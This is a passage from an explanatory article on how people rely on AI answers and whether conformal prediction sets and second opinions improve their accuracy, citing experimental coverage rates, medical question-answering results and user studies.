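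The third experiment, with 336 people, offered a second opinion only on request. Just over a third of those with this option used it at least once. Among the 31 who used it when the peers usually agreed with the AI, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% for similar people without the option, and underreliance did not rise significantly. They also asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51%) than when it was right (47%). This is the most promising result of the three experiments, but it comes from a small group who chose to ask. Although the researchers matched them with others by age, education and similar traits, those who asked may still have been more careful to begin with.

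### From multiple choice to open questions

Language models can produce conformal sets for multiple-choice questions, but the sets may include too many of the options to be useful. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two models on medical questions, without human users. The sets contained the correct answer almost exactly 90% of the time, as intended. To reach that rate, Qwen's sets had to include an average of 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic, and Jais's had to include 86% and 89%.

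Most questions to a chat assistant have no list of options. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to sample many responses to the same question, group those that mean the same thing and treat each group as a candidate. The right answer is then a candidate only if it appears in one of the samples. If the model gives it 5% of the time, 20 samples will miss it in 36% of cases, and no threshold can recover it. More samples would help, but each needs about as much computing as the original answer.

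The guarantee also depends on the held-out questions resembling the new ones. In the labelling experiment, coverage was 96% on ordinary photographs, but Zhang and colleagues found that it tended to be around 80% on distorted ones. A chat assistant's designers would need a large stock of questions with agreed answers, and would have to replace it as the news and people's interests changed. Even then, someone who asked about only one subject might get less than the promised average. In the medical test, where the promised coverage was 90%, Qwen's sets contained the right answer for 81% of English questions on microbiology and 78% of Arabic questions on surgery.

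Users must also be able to recognise the right answer in the set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two simulated users, an expert who always recognises the right answer and a guesser who picks at random. If sets of three answers included the right one 90% of the time, the expert would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 30%. The guesser would do better with a single answer from any model whose top answer is right more than 30% of the time.

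Real people fall somewhere in between. In the emotion task that Cresswell and colleagues set, the answer set contained the right emotion about 92% of the time, but people chose it only 59% of the time. The right answer was therefore available for at least four fifths of their mistakes. These participants knew what the emotions meant and could learn from seeing the correct answer after every choice. Someone who asks a chat assistant when Bob Marley's home became a museum, and is offered both 1986 and 1987, has no such advantage, although seeing both years might prompt a search.

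Extra answers took people little extra time in these experiments, but helped them only a little. Conformal sets made people faster on the task with names and did not significantly change their speed on the other two. In the labelling experiment, people took about 20 minutes to label 16 photographs, slightly longer with sets or ten guesses than with one guess. People with sets correctly labelled about half a photograph more on average than people with one guess, which was worth 12 cents in bonus payments. Second opinions from peers who often disagreed with the AI took more time without making people more accurate. Comparing several chat responses would probably take more effort than comparing labels of a word or two.

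To save effort, an assistant could show alternatives only when the model's confidence is low, as conformal prediction already does. For 56% of the ordinary photographs that Zhang and colleagues processed, the set held at most one label. But users are likely to read a single answer as a sign of certainty, and that trust may be misplaced. In the medical test, Qwen's single-answer sets were right for at most 87% of the English questions and 78% of the Arabic ones.
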